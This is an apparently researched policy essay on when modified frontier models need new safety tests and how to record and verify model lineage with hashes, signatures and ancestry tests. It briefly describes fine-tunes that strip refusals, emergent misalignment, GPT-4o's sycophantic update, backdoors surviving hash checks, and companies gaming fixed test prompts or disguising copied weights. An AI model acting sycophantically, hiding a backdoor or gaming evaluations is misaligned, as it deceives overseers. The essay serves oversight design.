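This assumes that Robinson's rough figure is right, that it covers all of Kimi K2.5's training, and that Cursor counts compute the way the Commission does. The last assumption is the least certain. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and it isn't obvious how much of the compute a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning qualifies. Even so, if the base figure is right, Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted.

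The count used to decide whether a model has systemic risk also includes compute spent on private synthetic data, even data the company discarded, and the compute used to produce any weights the company started from. Composer 2's total would be about four times Kimi K2.5's, so it would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if Kimi K2.5's total exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁴. In principle, a partner can start with a model below the threshold and build one that the law presumes to be among the most advanced.

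This doesn't settle Cursor's legal position, because the Commission would also need to establish that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model despite its focus on code, that Cursor placed it on the EU market, and that the training significantly changed it.

Suppose the office-software company fine-tunes Heron with 0.1% of the original compute. That is about 1/333 of the threshold, so the company is far from becoming a provider under the indicative test. The run could still be very large in absolute terms. If Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 0.1% is 3 × 10²³, three times the amount the Commission uses as a sign that a model trained from scratch is general-purpose.

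### American laws and company policies

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, largely lets frontier developers decide how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report. They must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define that phrase. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they make this decision. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in each report.

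This is more flexible than a compute threshold and easier to abuse, since a company can choose a lenient definition. At least outsiders can read the definition and compare it with what the company does.

The law mostly leaves partners out, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The office-software company could fine-tune Heron until it no longer refused anything and still fall outside the law. Heron's developer would be covered. Supplying the model to another company for use or modification counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. One could argue either way about whether a handover like OpenAI's to Microsoft in 2022 would count.

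New York nearly took a different approach to distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and its duties are due to begin on January 1, 2027. The EU guidelines, by contrast, exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, so a company that distils Heron could end up with a model that has much of Heron's ability but a small compute total.

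Developers' policies have combined compute and time triggers. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Time limits catch the slow build-up of small updates that a compute threshold alone would miss.

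OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered incremental updates and distilled models that showed an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covered changes in deployment, such as opening a model to fine-tuning, that made earlier reports inapplicable. Deployment changes are especially relevant to partners, because handing over a model can change the risk before anyone changes the weights. But a company can't notice an unexpected gain in capability unless it runs some tests on every update.

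These triggers are examples of what developers have tried. All three companies have since published newer policies, so a partner should check the current text. The companies wrote them all mainly for dangerous capabilities, so a model that became more flattering or less willing to refuse, without becoming more capable, might not have set them off.

### What compute misses

The European Commission has sensible reasons for using compute. Companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Because the threshold is relative, it treats large and small models alike. Almost every small company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers falls below it. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and says its approach may change.

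The proxy is a very poor measure of changes in behaviour. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a full fine-tune would have to use roughly 5 trillion to reach one third. Cao and colleagues weakened the model's refusals with 1,600 harmless examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is 1.6 million tokens, and the threshold is about three million times higher. Lowering the fraction would not fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch these runs would catch practically every fine-tuned model.

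A partner can change a model without using any training compute by replacing the system prompt, removing a filter, or giving the model new tools. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding, the software built around a model to extend what it can do, as one way a downstream developer can modify the model. Compression also needs little or no training, and it sometimes sharply weakens refusals.

Compute can also overstate how much a model has changed, since a partner could train for a long time on more of the same kind of data and end up with a similar model. That mistake would probably lead to unnecessary paperwork, which seems minor compared with missing a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

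The Commission's one-third test is mainly a way to decide who becomes a provider, not when a company should repeat its safety tests. Some of a provider's duties concern copyright and training data, and the amount of training is a reasonable guide for those. But the Commission also justifies the threshold by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. That suggests the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the experiments on refusal and emergent misalignment give little reason for confidence in that. The assumption may be safer for dangerous knowledge, which small fine-tunes rarely add.

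Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking at how behaviour changes instead. Evaluators can measure the change directly, by comparing the two models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. They can also predict it from facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning method, data and compute. Prediction is usually faster and cheaper, but Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments to establish how well those facts predict behaviour before anyone relies on them. Chen and colleagues' forecasting work is a first step towards that evidence.

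Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average hides, but it can also make a harmless change look serious, as with Kaya's mildly compressed models. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either approach because they consider that a legal and political choice. They are probably right, though this leaves regulators to set the threshold, which is the hardest part.

### Regulating partners or their suppliers

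If a regulator decides that a small fine-tune can need new safety tests, it still has to choose who must run them. Williams and colleagues compare three options.

A regulator could put duties directly on downstream developers, such as testing modified models for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. These duties would fall on the developer that made the change and knows what it did. But there are a great many downstream developers, from individuals to large corporations, and a small one may lack the access or information to assess the original model. A rule covering all of them would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work, so any rule would need criteria to identify the few developers that can raise risk to an unacceptable level.

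The regulator could instead require the original developer to limit the risk from modifications, by building in safeguards or restricting what partners can change. There are far fewer frontier developers than partners, and they have more money and expertise. But they can't predict every modification, and a developer liable for its partners' work may forbid harmless changes to protect itself. The regulator might also have no power to step in when the developer's measures fail.

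The lightest option adds no new regulation. It relies on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about when downstream developers are liable for harm. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not be enough. They recommend guidance for both original and downstream developers, and some duties on original developers to reduce the risk from modifications. Regulators should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on them.

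That order makes sense for hosted models. For example, a rule that made Amazon require a refusal test for Nova Forge models would reach every customer through one company. The order makes much less sense for open weights, because once Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5, it had no technical means of making anyone test a model built from it, and a licence condition would be slow to enforce. Only Cursor could realistically run the tests for a product like Composer 2.

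Responsibility for evaluating a changed model should therefore depend more on who controls the weights after the change than on who developed the original. If the developer still serves the model, it can evaluate the changed version. If the partner has the weights, the partner has to be responsible for the evaluation, perhaps with an exemption for small companies whose base model has no dangerous capabilities to unlock. Company size matters less when the base is a frontier model, because a small team can remove its refusals as easily as a large one.

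### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
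| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part around the weights, such as the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing power per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They offer the system as a starting point and don't settle the limits. They also link the Commission's one-third threshold to Article 25 of the AI Act, which is about high-risk systems. The guidelines instead base the threshold on a recital about modified models, so a lawmaker adopting the proposal would need to correct the reference.

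The triggers handle some familiar cases much better than compute does:

| Change | One-third test | Proposed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor trains Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 | Probably above the threshold | Capability, because coding scores rose sharply |
| A partner's harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals | Far below | Capability, if the fall is large enough |
| A partner trains on insecure code, and the model becomes hostile but still refuses harmful requests | Far below | Perhaps drift, if the prompts include open-ended questions |
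| OpenAI's April 2025 update makes GPT-4o sycophantic | Doesn't apply to the original developer | Probably drift, then component when OpenAI changed the system prompt |
| A partner removes a filter | No training to count | Component |

The emergent misalignment and sycophancy in the third and fourth rows were both serious, yet under this proposal they might lead only to updated documentation. The drift trigger should probably also require someone to find out what has changed, and to repeat the full evaluation if the change is worrying.

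Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because of the cost of compliance, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The requirement is also circular, because a company has to test the model to learn whether it needs to test the model. A cheap first check can solve this problem. A few hundred prompts for each version are enough to detect a five-point fall in refusals, which is a small job for any company that can fine-tune a frontier model. Expert tests of biological or hacking ability cost much more, so a company should have to run them only when the first check or the subject of the new training gives a reason to.

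False alarms would add to the cost. If a company runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A rule for re-evaluation should require a full evaluation only when a change is of meaningful size, because requiring one after every statistically significant result would soon lead to more evaluations than people would tolerate. The rule should also allow a repeat of the failed test on fresh prompts before the full evaluation begins.

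Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company that knows the test prompts can train its model to keep giving the same answers to them even if its behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the company hasn't seen, though they accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

A company could also make a large change through a series of small updates, deliberately or not. Suppose Heron refuses 95% of harmful requests, and ten successive updates each lower that rate by one percentage point. No single update would exceed a five-point limit, but the refusal rate would fall to 85%. Comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated one, not just the previous version, would solve this. The one-third test has a similar gap because the guidelines don't specify whether a partner's successive modifications are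 counted together, or how to treat small modifications by several partners.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to the component trigger than to the other two. Publishing exactly how a filter changed could help people get around it, and a system prompt may contain commercial work that competitors would like to copy. But the trigger would still serve most of its purpose if the company published only the date, the type of component and whether the change was meant to affect safety, and gave the details only to a regulator. The Commission must already keep confidential the business information it collects when supervising providers.

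The proposal fits hosted services best, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work. But the triggers could already cover some models built from open weights. Cursor hosts Composer, which started from open weights, so the triggers could apply to Cursor as to any other provider. They would still not cover someone who runs modified weights on their own machine.

For the office-software company, a workable rule would require a short safety test after any change to the weights, including compression, and after any other change meant to affect safety. Each change to the prompts or filters would also need a dated log entry. A full evaluation would follow if the short test found a meaningful change, if the new training covered a dangerous subject, or if the added compute passed one third. Heron's developer could supply the short test and the original model's results so that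 each partner doesn't have to invent its own test. Compute works well only as a backstop for very large changes, and this rule would use it that way.

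## What a lineage record should contain and how to check it

A rule that requires new tests after a change works only if someone has written down what changed. Before the office-software company can compare its latest model with the last fully evaluated one, it has to know which version that was, what has happened to the weights since, and who did it. This information is usually spread over several documents, which are easy to confuse:

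| Document | What a reader learns from it | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What the model is for, how it performs and where it fails | Heron refuses nearly all harmful requests |
| Inventory of components | What the product contains | Heron's weights, a filter model, a database and the serving software |
| Lineage record | Which models this one came from, who did each training step, and which tests apply to which version | The company fine-tuned Heron's September snapshot and then tested refusals |
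| Proof | Whether a statement in one of the other documents is true | A signed fingerprint of the weights matches the file on the server |

Even if Heron had an excellent card and a complete inventory, a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had tested refusals after the company's fine-tuning.

### Model cards since 2019

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card would cover the model's intended uses and its test results, including how the results differ between groups of people. Their two examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. One team could train a model like these for one job, and a short document could describe it well.

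Frontier developers have since expanded the format into long system cards, but most cards on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. A derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Documentation therefore gets thinner as the lineage gets longer and readers have more steps to track.

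A card is the publisher's own account. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that the format includes no check on whether the data, code or model is the one the card describes.

### The EU form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes closer to requiring a lineage record. Signatories promise to document the information listed in a standard form, which includes two fields about lineage.

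In the *Model Documentation Form*, the authenticity field is for evidence of where the model came from. The developer can give a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's files, or the web address of the service if it doesn't distribute them. The dependencies field is for the names and versions of any general-purpose models that the developer modified or fine-tuned to make this one. Access depends on the field:

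| Information | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | On request | On request | No |
| Dependencies | On request | On request | Yes, without having to ask |
| Main training steps | On request | On request | No |
| Models used to generate synthetic data | On request | On request | No |

The public has no right to any of this, though the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it.

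Withholding the hash from the companies that build on the model is odd, because a partner that has just received Heron's weights needs it to check that it has the right file. The *Transparency Chapter* allows the partner to request further information needed to understand the model or comply with the law, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The partner could argue that this includes the hash, but the developer could disagree. For a hosted model, a web address is weak evidence, since the developer can put new weights behind the same address.

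The dependencies field has gaps too. It covers only models "previously placed on the market", so it could miss an unreleased checkpoint that a developer handed over outside the EU. If a company distilled another model, the teacher model would probably appear under synthetic data, which partners don't see. Safety results have no field, and the code leaves them to its safety chapter.

The code's rule on old records is better. Signatories must keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model reaches the market, so someone investigating an incident in 2032 should be able to find out what a 2026 model came from. But most free and open-source models, which other people modify most freely, are exempt.

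### Ancestry on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets publishers link a model to its parent in a field called `base_model`. They can mark the new model as a fine-tune, a quantized copy, an adapter (a small set of added weights) or a merge. The field works well when publishers use it. For example, Laufer and colleagues could trace 146 descendants of one IBM model over five generations.

But the field is optional, and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent, according to a study by Horwitz and colleagues cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), though some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent. Even a completed entry links only to the parent's name, so it doesn't identify which saved version the publisher used. The label for a quantized copy omits the method and the number of bits, although some 4-bit methods weaken refusals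 far more than others. The field also has no place for tests.

Popular models have the same gaps. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, hired trained annotators to record the derivations of 2,875 heavily downloaded models because the site's metadata often lacked them. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models, so someone who downloads a well-known model may be getting a third party's altered copy.

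Researchers have tried to fill the gaps automatically. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that publishers had left more than half of the licence and derivation-method entries empty. Their system uses each model's configuration file, which contains the settings a program needs to load the model. Derived models tend to lose general settings, such as temperature, and gain ones specific to a task or a type of compression. Using these patterns and each model's tags, the system predicted the model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its task with 91.3%.

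Ajibode and colleagues then predicted the missing licences and methods for 167,089 models. This let them follow the method of derivation from model to model in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. The system predicts how someone derived a model but doesn't identify the parent, so it would not have connected Composer 2 to Kimi. Errors also add up along a chain. If each label had a 91.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three labels in a chain of three would be right only about 76% of the time. A record should therefore mark predicted entries as predictions.

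Complete records can also be wrong. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, checked a research dataset built from Hugging Face that uses numbered entries to link models to facts about them, including their ancestry. Every file passed its format checks. But in three of the four collections of facts, the numbering did not match the list of models, so software that relied on the numbers attached facts to the wrong models. In two of those collections, none of the 25,080 entries matched. Comparing the names exposed the error within seconds. Podstawski also found that looking for the parent's name in a model's card worked nearly as well on this dataset as the best published method for tracing lineage, but this only helps when the publisher has disclosed the parent.

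### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already exchange inventories of components. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a bill of materials as a nested inventory of the elements that make up a piece of software. If someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its bills to see which products contain that component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI.

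In October 2025, these extensions still left out much of what a lineage record needs. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats with its own list of 41 fields for checking language models. SPDX 3.0 covered names, licences and summaries of test results fairly well, while CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither had a clear place for the compression method, attached adapters or the results of tests on the running model.

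Experts don't fully agree on what the formats already cover. Nathanson and colleagues found no counterpart in SPDX for their list of file hashes, while Safronov and colleagues report that SPDX allows a checksum for each file. Companies may disagree in the same way when they fill in the forms. Safronov and colleagues also propose their own format, in which developers sign every component, but they leave open how much detail it should include about checkpoints. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends an older version of CycloneDX to cover model hashes, compression settings and checkpoints, which suggests that the standard fields weren't enough.

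In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list includes a hash of the weights, the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning, and the predecessor model, including any model used for distillation. If Cursor had published these entries for Composer 2, nobody would have had to intercept its traffic to identify Kimi as the predecessor model. Apple could publish the same entries to clarify whether it started from Gemini's weights, Gemini's answers or both.

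The list is voluntary, though, and has no separate element for the checkpoint or for compression. It has one for security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation, but other safety results would mostly be in a linked system card. The reader would again have to work out which version the developer had tested.

### What a hash can prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of `hello` starts with `2cf24dba`. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single bit of the input, and the hash then starts with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the hash of the weights file on a server matches the hash in a test report, the file on the server is the same as the one tested.

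Nathanson and colleagues tried this on a compressed copy of an OpenAI open-weight model. They changed one byte in a weights file, and their software blocked it from loading.

The same sensitivity makes a hash useless for measuring similarity, because a tiny change and a completely different model both produce a mismatch:

| File compared with the Heron weights that the developer tested | Same hash? | Related to Heron? | Do the refusal results apply? |
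|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same safeguards and settings |
| Same weights, saved in a different file format | No | Yes | Yes, with the same safeguards and settings |
| Heron after light fine-tuning | No | Yes | Only after a new test |
| 4-bit copy of Heron | No | Yes | Only after a new test |
| Unrelated model | No | No | No |

A match doesn't show that the model is safe, either. If Heron had a hidden backdoor when its developer computed the hash, every exact copy would contain the backdoor and still pass the check. A match only lets a reader apply one copy's test results to another, so it is only as useful as the test. The evaluator should compute the hash on the machine that runs the test, because a hash that the developer adds to the report later may belong to a file that nobody evaluated.

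A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone edits the record afterwards, the check will fail, but a false record can still have a valid signature.

### Signing each training step

A company can also sign a record of each training step as it happens. The record includes the hashes of the starting weights, the data and the resulting weights. For two consecutive steps on the same weights, the hashes should match:

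$$\text{hash}(\text{weights after step } k) = \text{hash}(\text{weights before step } k+1)$$

If they don't, someone changed the weights in between or started the next step from a different file.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this automatically. Developers upload their data, starting model and settings, and the platform runs the training, computes the hashes and signs the record. It reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added almost no time to the training. To keep the records trustworthy, the platform doesn't let developers run their own code, only a few approved workflows for small classification and regression models. The record doesn't cover deployment.

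A frontier developer would be very unlikely to run its main training on an outside platform. It could run similar software itself, but then its own signature would be the only evidence that the record was accurate. It could still send the hashes to an outside party on the day of each step, which would make it very hard to invent a different history after a dispute had begun.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

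When no trustworthy record exists, an investigator can look for traces of the parent in the weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a derived model stays close to its parent. A common measure of closeness is the cosine between the two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

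Their tool, modelDNA, reads the same sample positions in every model, so it needs only 100–300 MB of a roughly 15 GB model. It combines the cosine with three other signals, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. In the main test, it picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 derived models, and it flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs.

That is a good result, but the sample is small. If the pairs were independent, no errors in 107 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%, and 13 successes in 13 would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 79%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million comparisons of unrelated models.

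The tool can also estimate how much of each parent went into a merged model, if it has a list of possible parents. Monarch-7B's creator published a mix of 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It did not certify Monarch as a merge, however, because the remaining differences exceeded its conservative threshold.

Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge the tool's limits. It can't detect distillation, because student and teacher don't have to share any weights. It found no match for a model whose developers had added layers to the parent. A determined company could also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights, which would defeat three of the four signals. Other researchers have published attacks on fingerprints that once seemed robust.

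The tool mislabelled a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a compressed copy because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the cosine was 0.9998. The short runs that removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B probably also left its weights nearly unchanged. Even a near-perfect score on an ancestry test therefore can't show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare models' outputs instead. Their method sends the same prompts to the model in question and to a pool of possible ancestors. If one candidate's answers are closer to the model's than chance would explain, the method records that candidate as a likely ancestor and tests the rest again. It stops when no remaining candidate's answers are that close.

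The user chooses an acceptable risk of missing a true ancestor, such as 5%, and the method stays within that limit if there are enough prompts. Qiu and colleagues tested it on a collection of 455 models with up to three billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and selected 2.1 candidates on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model. But the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how often it selects unrelated models, and two models might give similar answers because their developers used similar data, so it is better for making a shortlist than for settling a dispute.

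### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model, on June 30, 2025. Four days later, an anonymous person or group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub that identified Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as a possible source. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quoted HonestAGI's claim of an "extraordinary correlation" between the two models.

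HonestAGI had measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, and plotted a curve for each model with one point per layer. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, while HonestAGI put the usual figure for unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost, HonestAGI also noted in its post that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

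Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab said on July 5 that it had developed the model independently and trained it from scratch on Huawei's own chips, rather than further training another company's model. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained.

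The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some Qwen code, but weak evidence that it reused the weights. Companies often reuse open-source code legitimately, and two models with unrelated weights can run on the same code.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, but a high value alone doesn't prove descent. A curve with one point per layer has few points, and two independent models could have similar curves if their weights vary in the same general way from the first layer to the last. An investigator therefore needs to know how often unrelated models score above 0.9, and the range of 0.3 to 0.7 was the accuser's own figure. If an investigator checked 20 unrelated pairs and none scored above 0.9, the true share above 0.9 could still be as high as 14%. Someone who searches many pairs for the closest match will also find some high scores by chance.

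The result justified an investigation but not a verdict, and Huawei also offered no proof for its denial. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Their tool now shows the scores of unrelated models next to every result, and its strongest conclusion is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. However, one of its four signals is the one HonestAGI used, so agreement on that signal alone would not independently confirm HonestAGI's result.

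Huawei could have offered much better evidence by showing its early checkpoints to a neutral examiner, without publishing them. Early checkpoints of a model trained from scratch have nearly random weights, while those of a model that started from Qwen should resemble Qwen. If Huawei had also given the checkpoints' hashes to an outside party during training, the examiner could have confirmed that the checkpoints predated the accusation.

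### A record for one partner deployment

Suppose the office-software company calls its writing assistant Quill. It receives Heron's finished weights, fine-tunes them on customer conversations and has a cloud host compress and serve the result. The first part of the record covers the weights (the hashes are shortened, and all the details are invented):

| Step | Who did it | Starting weights | Resulting weights |
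|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and mid-training | Heron's developer | Random | `heron-base`, hash `41d0…` |
| Post-training, including safety training | Heron's developer | `41d0…` | `heron-2026-09-14`, hash `9c7e…` |
| Fine-tuning on 1,600 customer conversations, seed 7 | Office-software company | `9c7e…` | `quill-1`, hash `b25a…` |
| Compression to 8 bits | Cloud host | `b25a…` | `quill-1-int8`, hash `e803…` |

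Each company signs its own rows. If the fine-tuning row started from `41d0…`, a reader would know that Quill had none of Heron's safety training.

The second part ties each test to a version:

| Test | Version tested | Result | Does it apply to Quill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Helpful-only Heron and `heron-2026-09-14` | Below the developer's limit | Probably, because the new training didn't cover biology |
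| 1,700 harmful requests | `heron-2026-09-14`, with Quill's prompt and filters | 95.0% refused | Only as a baseline |
| The same 1,700 requests | `quill-1-int8`, with Quill's prompt and filters | 93.1% refused | Yes |
| Outside test for deception | An early Heron checkpoint | No serious problem | Unknown, because nobody repeated it |

The refusal rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% range for the fall is about 0.3 to 3.5 points. The company had set a margin of five points in advance, so Quill passes. The last row is unflattering, but without it, readers could assume that the outside test covered Quill.

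The rest of the record is short. "Partner" here means the office-software company:

| Field | Entry | Public | Partner | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Heron, fine-tuned and compressed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent checkpoint | `heron-2026-09-14`, hash `9c7e…` | Label only | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Training steps and owners | The four rows above | Summary | Yes | Yes | On request |
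| Training data and settings | Full details of every step | No | For its own step | Yes | On request |
| Safeguards | Biology filter 3.2, system prompt 12 | Type and date | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Tests | The four rows above | Results and versions | Yes | Also the answers | On request |
| Approval to supply Heron | Developer's release committee, October 5 | Role and date | Yes | Yes | On request |
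| Approval to release Quill | Company's head of risk, November 2 | Role and date | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Served identifier | `quill-2026-11-02`, a fixed snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update triggers | Listed below | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The partner gets the parent's hash by default, which is not the case under the EU form. The auditor, an outside evaluator with confidential access, can recompute the hashes on the host's servers, repeat some of the refusal tests, and run an ancestry test on Heron and Quill.

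Three events trigger an update:

- Anyone changes the weights or the safeguards. The company logs the change, repeats the short safety test where its rule on retesting requires one, and gives any new weights their own identifier.
- Heron's developer finds a fault in `heron-2026-09-14` or withdraws it. The developer notifies every company that started from that checkpoint.
- An evaluator corrects or withdraws a test result. Whoever relied on it reviews the approval.

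Fault notices help partners most directly, because Heron's developer would have to tell them about a flaw like the one CrowdStrike found in R1.

### Secrecy and cost

Most fields in a lineage record don't give away trade secrets, though companies will object that the record does. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash, and version labels reveal little. The data and settings are more sensitive, so only the auditor sees all of them and the regulator has to request them. The EU form already works similarly, and the authorities that receive it have a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

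Public hashes carry a small risk. If two products had the same hash, competitors could discover an unannounced business relationship between the companies. The public version of Quill's record therefore leaves the hashes out.

A company can also commit to the confidential part without revealing it. It adds a long random string to the text and publishes the hash of the result. The random string prevents outsiders from guessing short entries and checking them against the hash. If a dispute arises, the company gives an auditor the text and the string, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed the record since publication.

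The effort of keeping records is a more serious objection. When Nathanson and colleagues filled in an early, much longer questionnaire for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many questions required information that Meta hadn't published or that nobody could verify. They concluded that filling in such records by hand was unsustainable at scale. They also found that a complete inventory didn't necessarily help anyone understand the security risks.

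Their remedies would work for lineage records too. They recommend favouring checkable facts, automating the entries, separating the developer's questions from the deployer's, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. Quill's record follows most of this advice. Heron's developer fills in its part once for all its partners, and training software can write most of the technical entries. Computing a hash is quick. A model with 200 billion weights takes up about 400 GB at two bytes per weight, so hashing it at half a gigabyte per second takes about 13 minutes.

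The safety tests take more effort than the paperwork, but the company needs the refusal test anyway to find out whether its fine-tuning did any harm. Small publishers could do much less. A hobbyist who compresses a model could record the parent model's hash, the compression method and the words "no safety tests". That would take a few minutes, and anyone who downloaded the model would know what they still had to check.
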